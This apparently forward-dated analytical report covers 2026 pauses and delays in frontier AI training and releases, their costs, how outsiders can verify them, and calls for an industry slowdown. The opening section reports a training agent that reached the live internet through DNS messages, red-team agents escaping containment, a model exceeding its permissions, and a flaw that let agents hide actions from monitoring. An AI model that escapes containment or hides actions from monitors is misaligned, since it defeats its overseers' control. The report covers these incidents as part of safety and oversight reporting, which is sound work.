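OpenAI had to stop again within weeks of restarting its large run. On 20 September an agent in training was trying to identify the writer of a blog post. OpenAI had given it a stored copy of the web and believed it had no live internet access. The agent discovered that it could send messages out through the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, and used this to question a public chatbot. It sent a test question about the capital of France, then 18 more questions.

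OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training, evaluation and use of tools with its most capable models. It decided to resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and carrying out more attacks on its own defences. It also abandoned the model involved, even though its training had correctly penalised the behaviour, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

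OpenAI tested its defences by having teams of AI agents try to escape. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its services, and some of the agents reached the live internet. After repairing these weaknesses, OpenAI resumed RL and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. That was 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The wider pause may have been slightly shorter, because OpenAI decided on it only after stopping the first run.

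The incident also tested OpenAI's emergency procedure from August, which told staff to pause an activity if they could not rule out a serious security breach within 30 minutes of an alert. In September the run was expected to stop automatically but did not, which left people unsure whether they should stop it. They stopped it about two and a half hours after a human reviewer had acknowledged the alert. An executive's order to slow down relies on the same kind of systems and procedures to identify the right jobs and stop them.

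### GPT-6.1 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model did not reliably keep to what it had permission to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In the other delays, companies repaired the model and released it a few weeks late, but OpenAI cancelled this version and released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November instead. Customers waited about two to six weeks longer for an improved Astra, depending on when in October the cancelled version would have appeared.

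Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted initial access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). A company might restrict a launch to watch how a small group uses the model before opening access to everyone, or because it lacks the chips to serve everyone at once. Argon is therefore weaker evidence of a safety delay than Mythos, which Anthropic withheld for four months, stating its reason.

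### Anthropic postpones pretraining

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He wrote that the delay was a precaution, and that there had been no incident or credible concern that one had occurred. Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

Anthropic wanted the time to protect its model weights from theft and improve its models' alignment. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, mainly from the teams responsible for RL, pretraining and running models. It was now moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, began replacing outside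 software with its own, and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

The transfers may slow Anthropic more than the postponement. Lifland estimates that a six-week delay to one run sets a company back only a few days, but that assumes other research continues. Anthropic's smaller research projects did continue, but without some of the people who would normally have worked on them. The more than 100 people transferred are only about 2% of Anthropic's staff, but probably a much larger share of the specialists who train its frontier models.

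According to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models that did not yet meet its standards and limited internal use of another while it finished testing. The postponements make customers wait, and the limit on internal use can slow the company's own researchers.

Anthropic plans to repeat only one of these steps, the 14-day waiting period, each time it finishes training a model that "advances the frontier". Researchers can use the time to look for faults before the model influences its successor. If Anthropic trained four such models a year, its capability researchers would go about eight weeks a year without access to the newest one. In practice the rule may make less difference than that, because the company already restricts some models during testing.

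Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, compares Anthropic's decision to delay training with OpenAI's September pause. OpenAI paused because an agent had reached the internet. Anthropic had no comparable emergency, so its delay is better evidence that a company's leaders can postpone training before anything has gone wrong.

### Weeks for training, months for releases

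The table lists the main delays of 2026.

| Company | When | What stopped | What continued | Stated reason | Who confirms it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February to June | General release of Mythos-class models | Access for cyber-defence partners | Safeguards against misuse were not ready | Amodei; outsiders knew of the model by April |
| OpenAI | Two weeks, before 18 August | RL on its latest models for deployment | Smaller runs, other research, products | Weak containment and monitoring | OpenAI |
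| OpenAI | Until 28 August | Its largest planned RL run | Smaller runs and evaluations | Needed more security and evidence of alignment | OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Several weeks, announced 31 August | Higher-risk RL environments, external cyber tests | Lower-risk RL | Alignment and security | Anthropic |
| Meta | Disclosed in September | Launch of a Muse model | Unclear | Safety and security | Zuckerberg |
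| OpenAI | 20 September to 1 October | Training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Work with less capable models | An agent reached the internet | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Planned for October | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Work on later versions | The model exceeded its permissions in tests | Wall Street Journal |
| Google | From 30 September | General access to Gemini 4 Argon | Restricted access | Unclear | Google |
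| Anthropic | November to January or later | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller projects, product launches | Theft of weights, alignment | Anthropic, including its IPO filing |

Companies have delayed releases for months but training only for weeks. OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 for nine months, and Anthropic withheld Mythos for four. OpenAI's two general pauses of reinforcement learning lasted 14 days and at most 11 days, and its largest run was on hold for about six weeks at most. Anthropic's postponement of pretraining will last a similar length of time unless the company extends it.

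Training pauses may be shorter than release delays because they leave expensive chips and researchers underused, while a company that withholds a finished model can still use it internally. But the companies also stopped for different reasons. OpenAI paused training to repair specific faults and could then resume, while Anthropic needed longer to build safeguards that would let the whole public use Mythos.

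All of these delays would fit within a 12-month lead. Rivals have typically needed three to four months to match a record on Epoch AI's index, which would give a leader enough time to complete one of the training pauses, but not a delay as long as the one to Mythos.

OpenAI's pauses mostly followed incidents, and Anthropic restricted RL after it disclosed its own breaches. An incident makes a slowdown easier to order, because employees and investors can see what the company has to fix. But by then the company is too late to prevent the first failure. With Mythos, GPT-6.1 and Anthropic's next pretraining run, the companies acted before the public used the model or before training began.

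Executives appear to have made these decisions themselves. There is no public evidence that Anthropic's trustees, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or a government ordered any of them. OpenAI told the White House about its plans for Astra voluntarily, according to a White House official quoted by Axios. The cases therefore support the view that chief executives can order a short slowdown without losing their jobs, but none involved a board trying to impose a slowdown on an unwilling chief executive.

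OpenAI and Anthropic account for almost all recorded training pauses. Neither xAI nor DeepSeek is known to have postponed a frontier model over safety. Musk has repeatedly missed his target dates for Grok models, and xAI has restricted features after public scandals, but those restrictions applied to products people were already using. DeepSeek's successor to R1 was delayed in 2025, which the Financial Times attributed to trouble training it on Huawei's chips. Both companies disclose less than Anthropic, so they could have paused something without announcing it.

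### What outsiders can verify

Outsiders can check a release date by trying to use the model, and they can also confirm part of the time a company withheld it. METR tested an early Mythos model in March 2026 and Anthropic announced Mythos in April, so it existed well before June. The February date relies on Amodei's account.

Training pauses are much harder to check. OpenAI described its two-week pause only after it was over, and neither of its main posts on the subject gives the start and end dates. It announced on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October, so for about three weeks anyone relying on its public statements, including rivals deciding whether to slow down too, would have thought the pause was still in force.

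METR and Redwood Research, which had some access to OpenAI's systems, reported in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Their review is independent evidence that OpenAI had faults to repair, but not of how much training stopped or for how long.

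Tech Trenches makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's six-week delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin in January. The company also decides when its security is good enough. The blog adds that Amodei did not promise to publish a log of which jobs used a new model during its 14-day wait, so an outsider could not tell whether the company had kept its rule.

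Anthropic's filing with US regulators is some evidence for the six-week delay. On 26 October, before the planned start, the company told investors that it had recently delayed pretraining a new base model by more than a month to protect its weights. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences. The filing was also public five weeks before Amodei's essay, so he is unlikely to have invented the delay for the essay. But the filing doesn't show that Anthropic would have been ready to start in November.

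Embedded evaluators could answer some of these questions. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and Amodei wrote in November that the company had begun working with such evaluators. Evaluators could compare the training schedule with the jobs that ran, and check who had used a new model during its first 14 days. But an evaluator's findings help the public only if the company lets the evaluator publish them. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its study of AI progress.

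A company could make its next pause easier to verify by publishing the planned start date of a training run, then letting an evaluator confirm when the run began and what the company used the chips for in the meantime. Publishing the date would have the disadvantage of telling rivals something about the company's schedule, but they already learn the outline when it announces a delay, and they have little reason to match a pause they cannot confirm.

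### Whether the delays slowed the companies down

Critics mainly object that customers hardly noticed the delays. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before the company went public. Tech Trenches concludes that the delay affected a training run nobody could see, while the products Anthropic needed to sell that quarter "arrived on schedule". The blog also argues that Anthropic's warnings tend to coincide with product launches or fundraising, but concedes that it cannot prove anyone planned the timing.

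OpenAI's record supports the objection too. It released Astra less than four weeks after announcing that it would delay the model. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) noted in August that the company had said from the start that it would eventually release Astra.

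However, new products are weak evidence that research did not slow down. A company usually releases a model months after starting to train it, so a pause in August or November would mostly affect later products. Anyone judging whether Anthropic's postponement mattered will have to look at its 2027 releases. The launches do show that the companies protected their current income while slowing work on future models.

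Siegler mentions less flattering explanations for the summer's slowdowns. The companies might have wanted to control spending before selling shares to the public, or they might have run short of compute. A shortage doesn't fit OpenAI's behaviour well, since its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the compute needed for the model use it covered. It is harder to rule out that the companies wanted to look responsible before a stock market listing, because they would have made the same announcements if they were sincerely concerned about safety.

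OpenAI replies that its stricter standards made frontier research much slower and more costly. Its safety researcher Boaz Barak wrote that he was proud of the company for "erring on the side of caution" with Astra. Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue and large parts of its lead, and he never claimed it would stop releasing products. He conceded in October that the company could have handled some of Calvin's criticism better.

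The replies are most convincing where outsiders could see what a company gave up. OpenAI cancelled the public release of GPT-6.1 while competing closely with Anthropic, and Anthropic kept Mythos from most paying customers for months. The training pauses may have set the companies back more, but the public knows about them mainly from the companies' own accounts.

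## What delays cost and how rivals responded

When a company releases a model late, it loses the sales the model would have brought in. Postponing a training run doesn't affect sales until months later, but the company keeps paying for its chips in the meantime. Either kind of delay also gives rivals time to catch up. Revenue, contract and usage figures give a rough idea of these costs and of whether rivals took advantage.

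### What a late model costs

Anthropic took in $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier, according to Mint's *Explained*. It took in about $17 billion in the third quarter, or $1.3 billion a week. If a new model raised sales by 10%, releasing it six weeks late would cost about $800 million in sales at that rate. The 10% is an illustration, and the real effect would depend on how much better the new model was than its rivals.

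A short delay probably loses few existing customers. *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025) reports a survey of 150 technical leaders by Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic. Over the previous year, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier and only 11% had changed suppliers. But business spending on language models had more than doubled in six months, so a supplier could keep its customers and still lose market share if new spending went elsewhere. Menlo estimates that OpenAI's share of business usage fell from 50% in 2023 to 25% in mid-2025.

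Keeping a model from the company's own researchers slows development. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that the company's use of AI probably accounted for around 80% of the speed-up, according to Tech Trenches. On those figures, giving up AI help entirely would slow Anthropic from 2 times its old pace to 1.2 times, a 40% reduction. Withholding only the newest model for two weeks would slow development far less, because researchers could still use the previous one.

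### What Anthropic owes for compute

Anthropic left the total of its spending commitments blank in the S-1 registration statement it filed on 26 October, so outsiders estimated it. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, and MarketWatch's estimate was up to $807 billion. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cautioned that MarketWatch had combined firm commitments with spending that might never happen.

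On 2 November Anthropic disclosed that it had signed contracts and leases worth $895.4 billion, nearly all for data centres and chips, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). About $213.8 billion of this is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing and permits. The remaining $680 billion or so is harder to escape. The total excludes another $125 billion to $150 billion of Google chips that Anthropic expects to receive between 2028 and 2031.

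The table lists the largest contracts, with amounts from Infobae. The terms come from Infobae and from Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, which described an earlier draft of the filing.

| Supplier | Commitment | When Anthropic can get out |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion in equipment leases | Only after a default |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
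| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | With 90 days' notice, from March 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion by April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, starting in November 2026 | Only after a serious breach by Microsoft |

If Anthropic uses less computing than it promised to buy from Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. The SpaceX contract is the easiest to leave, but SpaceX also owns xAI, so if Anthropic cancelled to slow down, a competitor could use the chips.

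Anthropic can comfortably afford a short delay, such as one of six weeks. On 30 September it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, and about $69.8 billion of its commitments fall due in the 12 months after that. But it has to pay about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, an average of more than $100 billion a year. Its third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, and it made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter. Anthropic has to keep growing to pay its suppliers, so a slowdown that stopped its growth for a year or two would be dangerous.

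Some of Anthropic's financing would also become more expensive. Anthropic can pay Broadcom up to $42 billion of its lease bills in notes that convert into shares. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, the interest rate on these notes rises from 9% to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. On the full amount, that would add almost $1.7 billion a year. Broadcom could then also convert the notes into shares at 15% below the market price.

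However, a company that postpones a training run can use the chips for other work, such as serving customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion of its $8.9 billion compute bill on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Most of the rest went to training, research and internal use. Customers wanted more computing than the company could supply, and in the third quarter it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at prices well above what it usually pays. Chips freed by a postponed run could have met some of that demand.

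In the first half, each dollar Anthropic spent serving customers brought in almost $7 of revenue. Shifting many more chips to this work would earn less per dollar, since Anthropic might have to cut prices to sell so much more. It would also work only while customers still wanted the existing models. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so during a long slowdown new chips would keep arriving while its models fell further behind.

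### Withholding Mythos

Anthropic's revenue grew quickly during the four months it withheld its Mythos-class models from general release. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $9 billion by January 2026 and that the company expected it to exceed $50 billion by the end of July. Revenue rose from $4.8 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second.

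Anthropic's market share didn't visibly suffer either. Vercel, whose service lets developers switch easily between AI models, publishes how much they spend on each. TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI' as it grabs most revenue* reports that Anthropic's share of that spending had exceeded 60% every month since December 2025 and reached 65.1% in July. The article also suggests that anticipation of the Mythos release helped Anthropic's reputation.

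Nobody knows what Anthropic would have earned by releasing Mythos in February, so these figures do not show that the delay cost it nothing. The lost sales were probably smaller than the interest in Mythos would suggest, because Anthropic was already short of computing capacity and might have had trouble serving the model to everyone who wanted it.

Amodei's claim that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk" of its lead is his own estimate, made in reply to a critic he wanted to persuade that the company makes sacrifices for safety. Epoch AI's scores support part of the claim. OpenAI matched Mythos's general ability within about twelve weeks, so Anthropic lost most of the period in which it could have sold a clearly better model. But OpenAI must have begun that work before it could respond to Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos back. Anthropic gave up less of its lead in research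 because its staff could keep using Mythos.

News of Anthropic's Mythos model appears to have increased the pressure on Google to go faster. At an April meeting, just after Anthropic previewed the model, Sergey Brin told hundreds of employees that Google DeepMind needed to speed up, according to one anonymous source in Reuters' *Race to regain AI model supremacy*. A company that holds back a model but announces its capabilities may slow its own sales while giving competitors a reason to hurry.

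Google postponed its flagship model by two months because the model still trailed its rivals in areas such as coding. Outsiders who saw only the missed date could easily have mistaken the delay for caution.

### OpenAI's pauses

It is harder to tell how OpenAI's pauses in August and September affected its business. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing, but Altman then said the listing would not happen in 2026. The company therefore had no duty to publish quarterly accounts, and no published series of its revenue or users is detailed enough to separate the effect of a two-week pause from the effects of other events that summer.

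The best available comparison is with Anthropic, which Mowshowitz judged to have struggled relative to OpenAI in the third quarter. That quarter included all of OpenAI's August pause and the first part of its September one. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%. Mowshowitz attributed this partly to customers' dislike of several Claude models and to how impressive Astra was, and said demand may also be seasonal. OpenAI's pauses clearly did not drive its customers to its main rival. But the pauses stopped training rather than products, so any loss of customers would come later.

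Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra affected customers sooner. In late October, Mowshowitz thought Claude Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available and expected it to stay the best at least until OpenAI released GPT-6.2. He predicted an impressive fourth quarter for Anthropic. GPT-6.1 might have ended Opus 5.5's lead a few weeks earlier, though nobody outside OpenAI could compare the two models.

### Gemini 4 Neon

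Anthropic's postponement of pretraining coincided with Google's strongest run of releases in a year. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of a news article, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, ending with Gemini 4 Neon. Google claimed first place for Neon on an index of coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test software with little supervision. The Japanese site Gigazine said Neon scored level with Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 at about half the cost per task.

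Customers responded quickly. OpenRouter, another service that sells developers access to many models, reported that on a Sunday after the launch its users spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in 2026. A month earlier, Google had received about a quarter of users' combined spending on the two companies. Zonebourse's *Google bouscule la domination d'Anthropic dans l'IA* (2026) reports these figures and an estimate by the firm TickerTrends that annualised revenue from Antigravity, Google's coding platform, rose by almost 65% in four weeks, to $590 million.

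Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that Gemini 4 Neon had processed more than 100 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text developers count to measure usage, within two weeks. He also said that subscriptions to Google's most expensive AI plan had more than doubled since Gemini 4 launched. NDTV Profit's *Gemini Usage Hits All-Time High, Gemini 4 Neon Crosses 100 Trillion Tokens* notes that he did not disclose the number of subscribers and that token counts do not measure the number of users.

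OpenRouter's customers also differ from the wider market. In one week of June they used 47.1 trillion tokens across all models, with cheap Chinese models ranked highest, according to NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek To MiniMax*. By Pichai's figures, Neon alone averaged about 50 trillion a week through Google's own service. Developers who use OpenRouter can change models easily and seem to care a lot about price, so they probably moved to Neon sooner than large companies would. Anthropic still received 55% of large companies' spending on model APIs, compared with 9% for Google, according to Menlo Ventures figures cited by Zonebourse.

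Anthropic's slowdown almost certainly did not cause these customers to move to Google. Neon came out 12 days before Amodei's essay and less than four weeks after Anthropic's filing first mentioned the delay, and a new model takes longer than that to build. Anthropic had also just released Fable 5.2, so customers could have chosen a recent model from Anthropic. Their move mainly shows how fast some buyers switch when a rival offers similar quality at a lower price. If the postponed run leaves Anthropic without a competitive model for part of 2027, the company could lose customers just as quickly.

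### Why Anthropic's shares rose

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay, and closed at $106.45, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WSOC-TV. Too much else happened that day to conclude that investors rewarded the company for slowing down.

MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, added Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading. Funds that track an index have to buy the shares in it, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* explains. A German market report, *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), also mentions speculation that November revenue had beaten expectations and reports of an upcoming encryption announcement. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Gap Up* noted a wider recovery in AI shares. Anthropic's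 share price was already volatile and had fallen to $73.85 five days earlier.

Investors also already knew about the delay. Anthropic had told them in October that it had postponed pretraining by more than a month, and had warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. They still paid $83 a share at the offering, above the planned range of $70 to $78. The offering price is slightly better evidence that investors could tolerate a six-week delay than the rise on 30 November, but it does not show that they welcomed it.

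Alphabet's shareholders seemed less patient in the summer. The company's shares fell 7% in July, when it raised its AI spending without giving a date for its next flagship model, and almost 4% in August, when it announced the changes at Google DeepMind, according to the Greek site Reporter.gr. Investors may have objected to the spending as much as to the missing date. They also had reason to think Google was late because it had fallen behind, whereas Anthropic had recently released a leading model and chose to wait.

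### How each company pays for a delay

When Anthropic listed, it sold about $81 billion of shares to the public and another $26 billion privately, which gave it a lot of money to survive a slowdown. Its share price now moves every day, but outside shareholders cannot outvote its founders. Its contracts constrain it more because they remain in force whatever shareholders think.

Anthropic made 48% of its first-half revenue through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell or develop competing models. It also owes Google at least $121.3 billion for computing, even if it doesn't use it. If Anthropic slowed down, Google could therefore win customers from it and still collect that money.

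OpenAI still depends on private investors, who can refuse to join the next funding round but have no daily share price to react to. Reuters compared Anthropic's commitments with OpenAI's Stargate project, a $500 billion plan for data centres. OpenAI expects to share those costs with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX, so the total overstates what OpenAI alone would owe during a slowdown. Partners who have paid for data centres also want them used. OpenAI nevertheless paused training twice in two months, so its need for capital did not prevent short pauses.

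Google can pay for AI research with income from advertising and cloud computing, and it designs its own chips. It could afford a long delay more easily than either rival, but its leaders still want to win. Its trouble keeping up with rivals in 2026 led to a drop in its share price, a new head of model development and pressure from a co-founder. Several prominent researchers left around the same time, including Noam Shazeer for OpenAI and John Jumper for Anthropic, though neither is known to have left because Google had fallen behind.

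### What rivals copied

The history of embedded evaluators lends some support to Amodei's claim that good practices spread through the industry. After Amodei promised in September to let them into Anthropic, Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. By the end of the month, six companies had signed a White House accord that included working with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

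But it is not clear that Anthropic started the practice. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI had already let one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research try it from 21 July to 11 August. METR's study inside Anthropic began the next day. The two companies may have been responding to the same incidents, or to requests for access from the same evaluators.

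Competition may have had more effect on the terms given to evaluators. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the public summary of its summer pilot, and the evaluators could not independently reveal what it had removed. Anthropic gave METR much more freedom. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, six researchers received company laptops and office space, and Anthropic gave up its right to block what they published. It can ask for cuts only in narrow categories, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the cuts are justified.

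On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI cannot demand a cut merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. These terms are closer to Anthropic's than the pilot's were. Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they still fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised. For example, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge, so political pressure may explain them just as well as Anthropic's example does.

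Anthropic's arrangements have weaknesses too. It named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays it directly. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports, and a group of evaluators has publicly argued against such ties. If rivals copy the easiest version of a practice, it can spread without making anyone much safer.

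Amodei says practices spread because recruits tell other companies why they chose Anthropic. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise a practice to appear to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead other employers to overestimate its importance. Either way, a rival can let in a few evaluators without giving up months of progress. Its main risk is that they will take secrets to a competitor. Postponing a model is a much larger sacrifice, so a company's willingness to copy the use of evaluators is weak evidence that it would copy a delay.

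The closest thing to a matching slowdown came in August, when Anthropic announced a pause 13 days after OpenAI did. Anthropic had at first seen no need to pause, so OpenAI's example may have influenced it, but the break-ins by Anthropic's own models were reason enough. Zuckerberg said Meta's delay was due to the company's own concerns.

No developer is known to have said it delayed a model because a rival did. On the day Amodei announced the pretraining delay, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how much more intelligent than people AI should become, but UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports no similar delay at OpenAI. Google continued to promote Neon. Google executive Logan Kilpatrick had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, but he did not present them as a reason to slow down.

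Rivals had little opportunity to follow any of these delays. OpenAI disclosed its August pause only after it had ended, and even a six-week interruption is short when companies plan large training runs and order chips many months ahead. A rival that wanted to match or exploit such a delay might not have been able to change its plans in time. No frontier developer has tried a year-long slowdown announced in advance, so it is still unknown how competitors would respond to one.

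## Calls for a joint slowdown and what stands in the way

Frontier developers have so far paused or postponed training for weeks at a time. During 2026, many of their executives and employees argued that a much longer slowdown would require rivals to slow down too. They know the companies better than outsiders do, but their argument is also convenient because it gives each company an excuse not to slow down first.

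### What Anthropic and the employees asked for

In June, in *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic argued that a pause by one lab "accomplishes much less" than a joint one. It expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-funded labs in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions. They would first have to agree on what would start the pause, what would end it and who would judge. The offer carried little immediate risk for Anthropic because nobody could yet meet those conditions. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), OpenAI argued the same week that elected governments should decide the pace of AI development.

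The employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed in late July. Its signers wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools so that a slowdown would be possible later, but they did not ask for one now.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), akrolsmir's copy of the signatory list, lists 1,134 signers as of 28 July, 867 of them under their own names. The total later passed 1,300. Because people chose whether to sign, the number does not show what share of AI company staff agrees. The signers also had different reasons. In Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Drake Thomas of Anthropic guesses there is a 40% chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction. Dean Ball, another signer, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate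 still much faster than today's.

The signers accepted that no lab could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. Supporting the letter required little of a company, because the letter asked the government to act.

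### The September plan

Amodei used the letter's phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed first embedding evaluators in every frontier company. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and coordination with authoritarian governments would come last. Of these, Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult and need government support.

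He also estimated that an extra "year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if companies used the time to improve alignment. But he believes the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another and seldom more than a year ahead of China. By his estimates, no single company's lead is long enough to provide that extra time, and the American industry's lead over China might not be either.

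*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed versions of the plan within hours. Musk replied "Dario is right", which did not commit xAI to anything. Hassabis no longer ran Google DeepMind from day to day, so his support did not commit the company either. Zuckerberg suggested that the industry did not need a general slowdown.

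### Two essays on 30 November

Amodei's second essay moved from coordination to legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises his five principles, which would apply only to frontier developers:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
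- Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators.
- A much more capable model could not help to improve later ones for 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
- Regulators would block models that passed certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match.

Amodei gave no values for the thresholds. He wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm. He argued that self-regulation is not enough because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public.

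Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait, but Amodei wants everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. The gap roughly suggests how much delay he thinks one company can bear alone. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic calls its wait an experiment and may lengthen it.

On the same day, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which society could relax as safety measures improved. They also wanted developers to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* reports that OpenAI would base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, alongside other tests. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mostly have to show that people could still monitor what its models were doing.

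OpenAI wrote that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards. It also said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control to it. Altman called the limit on intelligence a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot.

### Would each company slow down if the others did?

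Whether a joint slowdown could last depends on whether the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma or in a stag hunt, like the two countries in Carlsmith's example. The table shows illustrative payoffs for one company in each game, with higher numbers being better. The rival faces the same choices.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 4 in a prisoner's dilemma, 2 in a stag hunt | 1 |

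The two games differ only in what a company gains by racing while its rival slows down. If that gain is 4, the company always races, and an agreement will last only if someone punishes cheating. If the gain is 2, perhaps because the winner would have to live with a dangerous technology, the company slows down when it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. If the gain is 2.5, the company needs to be 67% sure that its rival will slow down. Such confidence is harder to reach with more rivals. If each of four rivals has an independent 90% chance of slowing down, the chance that all four will is only 66%.

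Axios and the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes, both describe the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, disagrees. He argues that the danger is now so great that a lab should stop capabilities research even if no other lab does, and that stopping would make it easier for others to follow. If he is right, slowing down alone would be worth more than 1 in the table, and a company would slow down whatever its rival did. Mowshowitz disagreed with Irving in August, but much less confidently than two weeks earlier.

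Public statements cannot show which game the companies are in, because a company wants its rivals to slow down in either one. Actions that require a company to give something up are better evidence. Anthropic gave METR the freedom to publish most of what it found, and OpenAI released its perplexity figures even though they were commercially sensitive. Such steps help rivals trust the company that takes them, which matters in a stag hunt but is of little use to a company that intends to race whatever its rivals do. But they also impress regulators and customers, so a company that intends to race might take them too.

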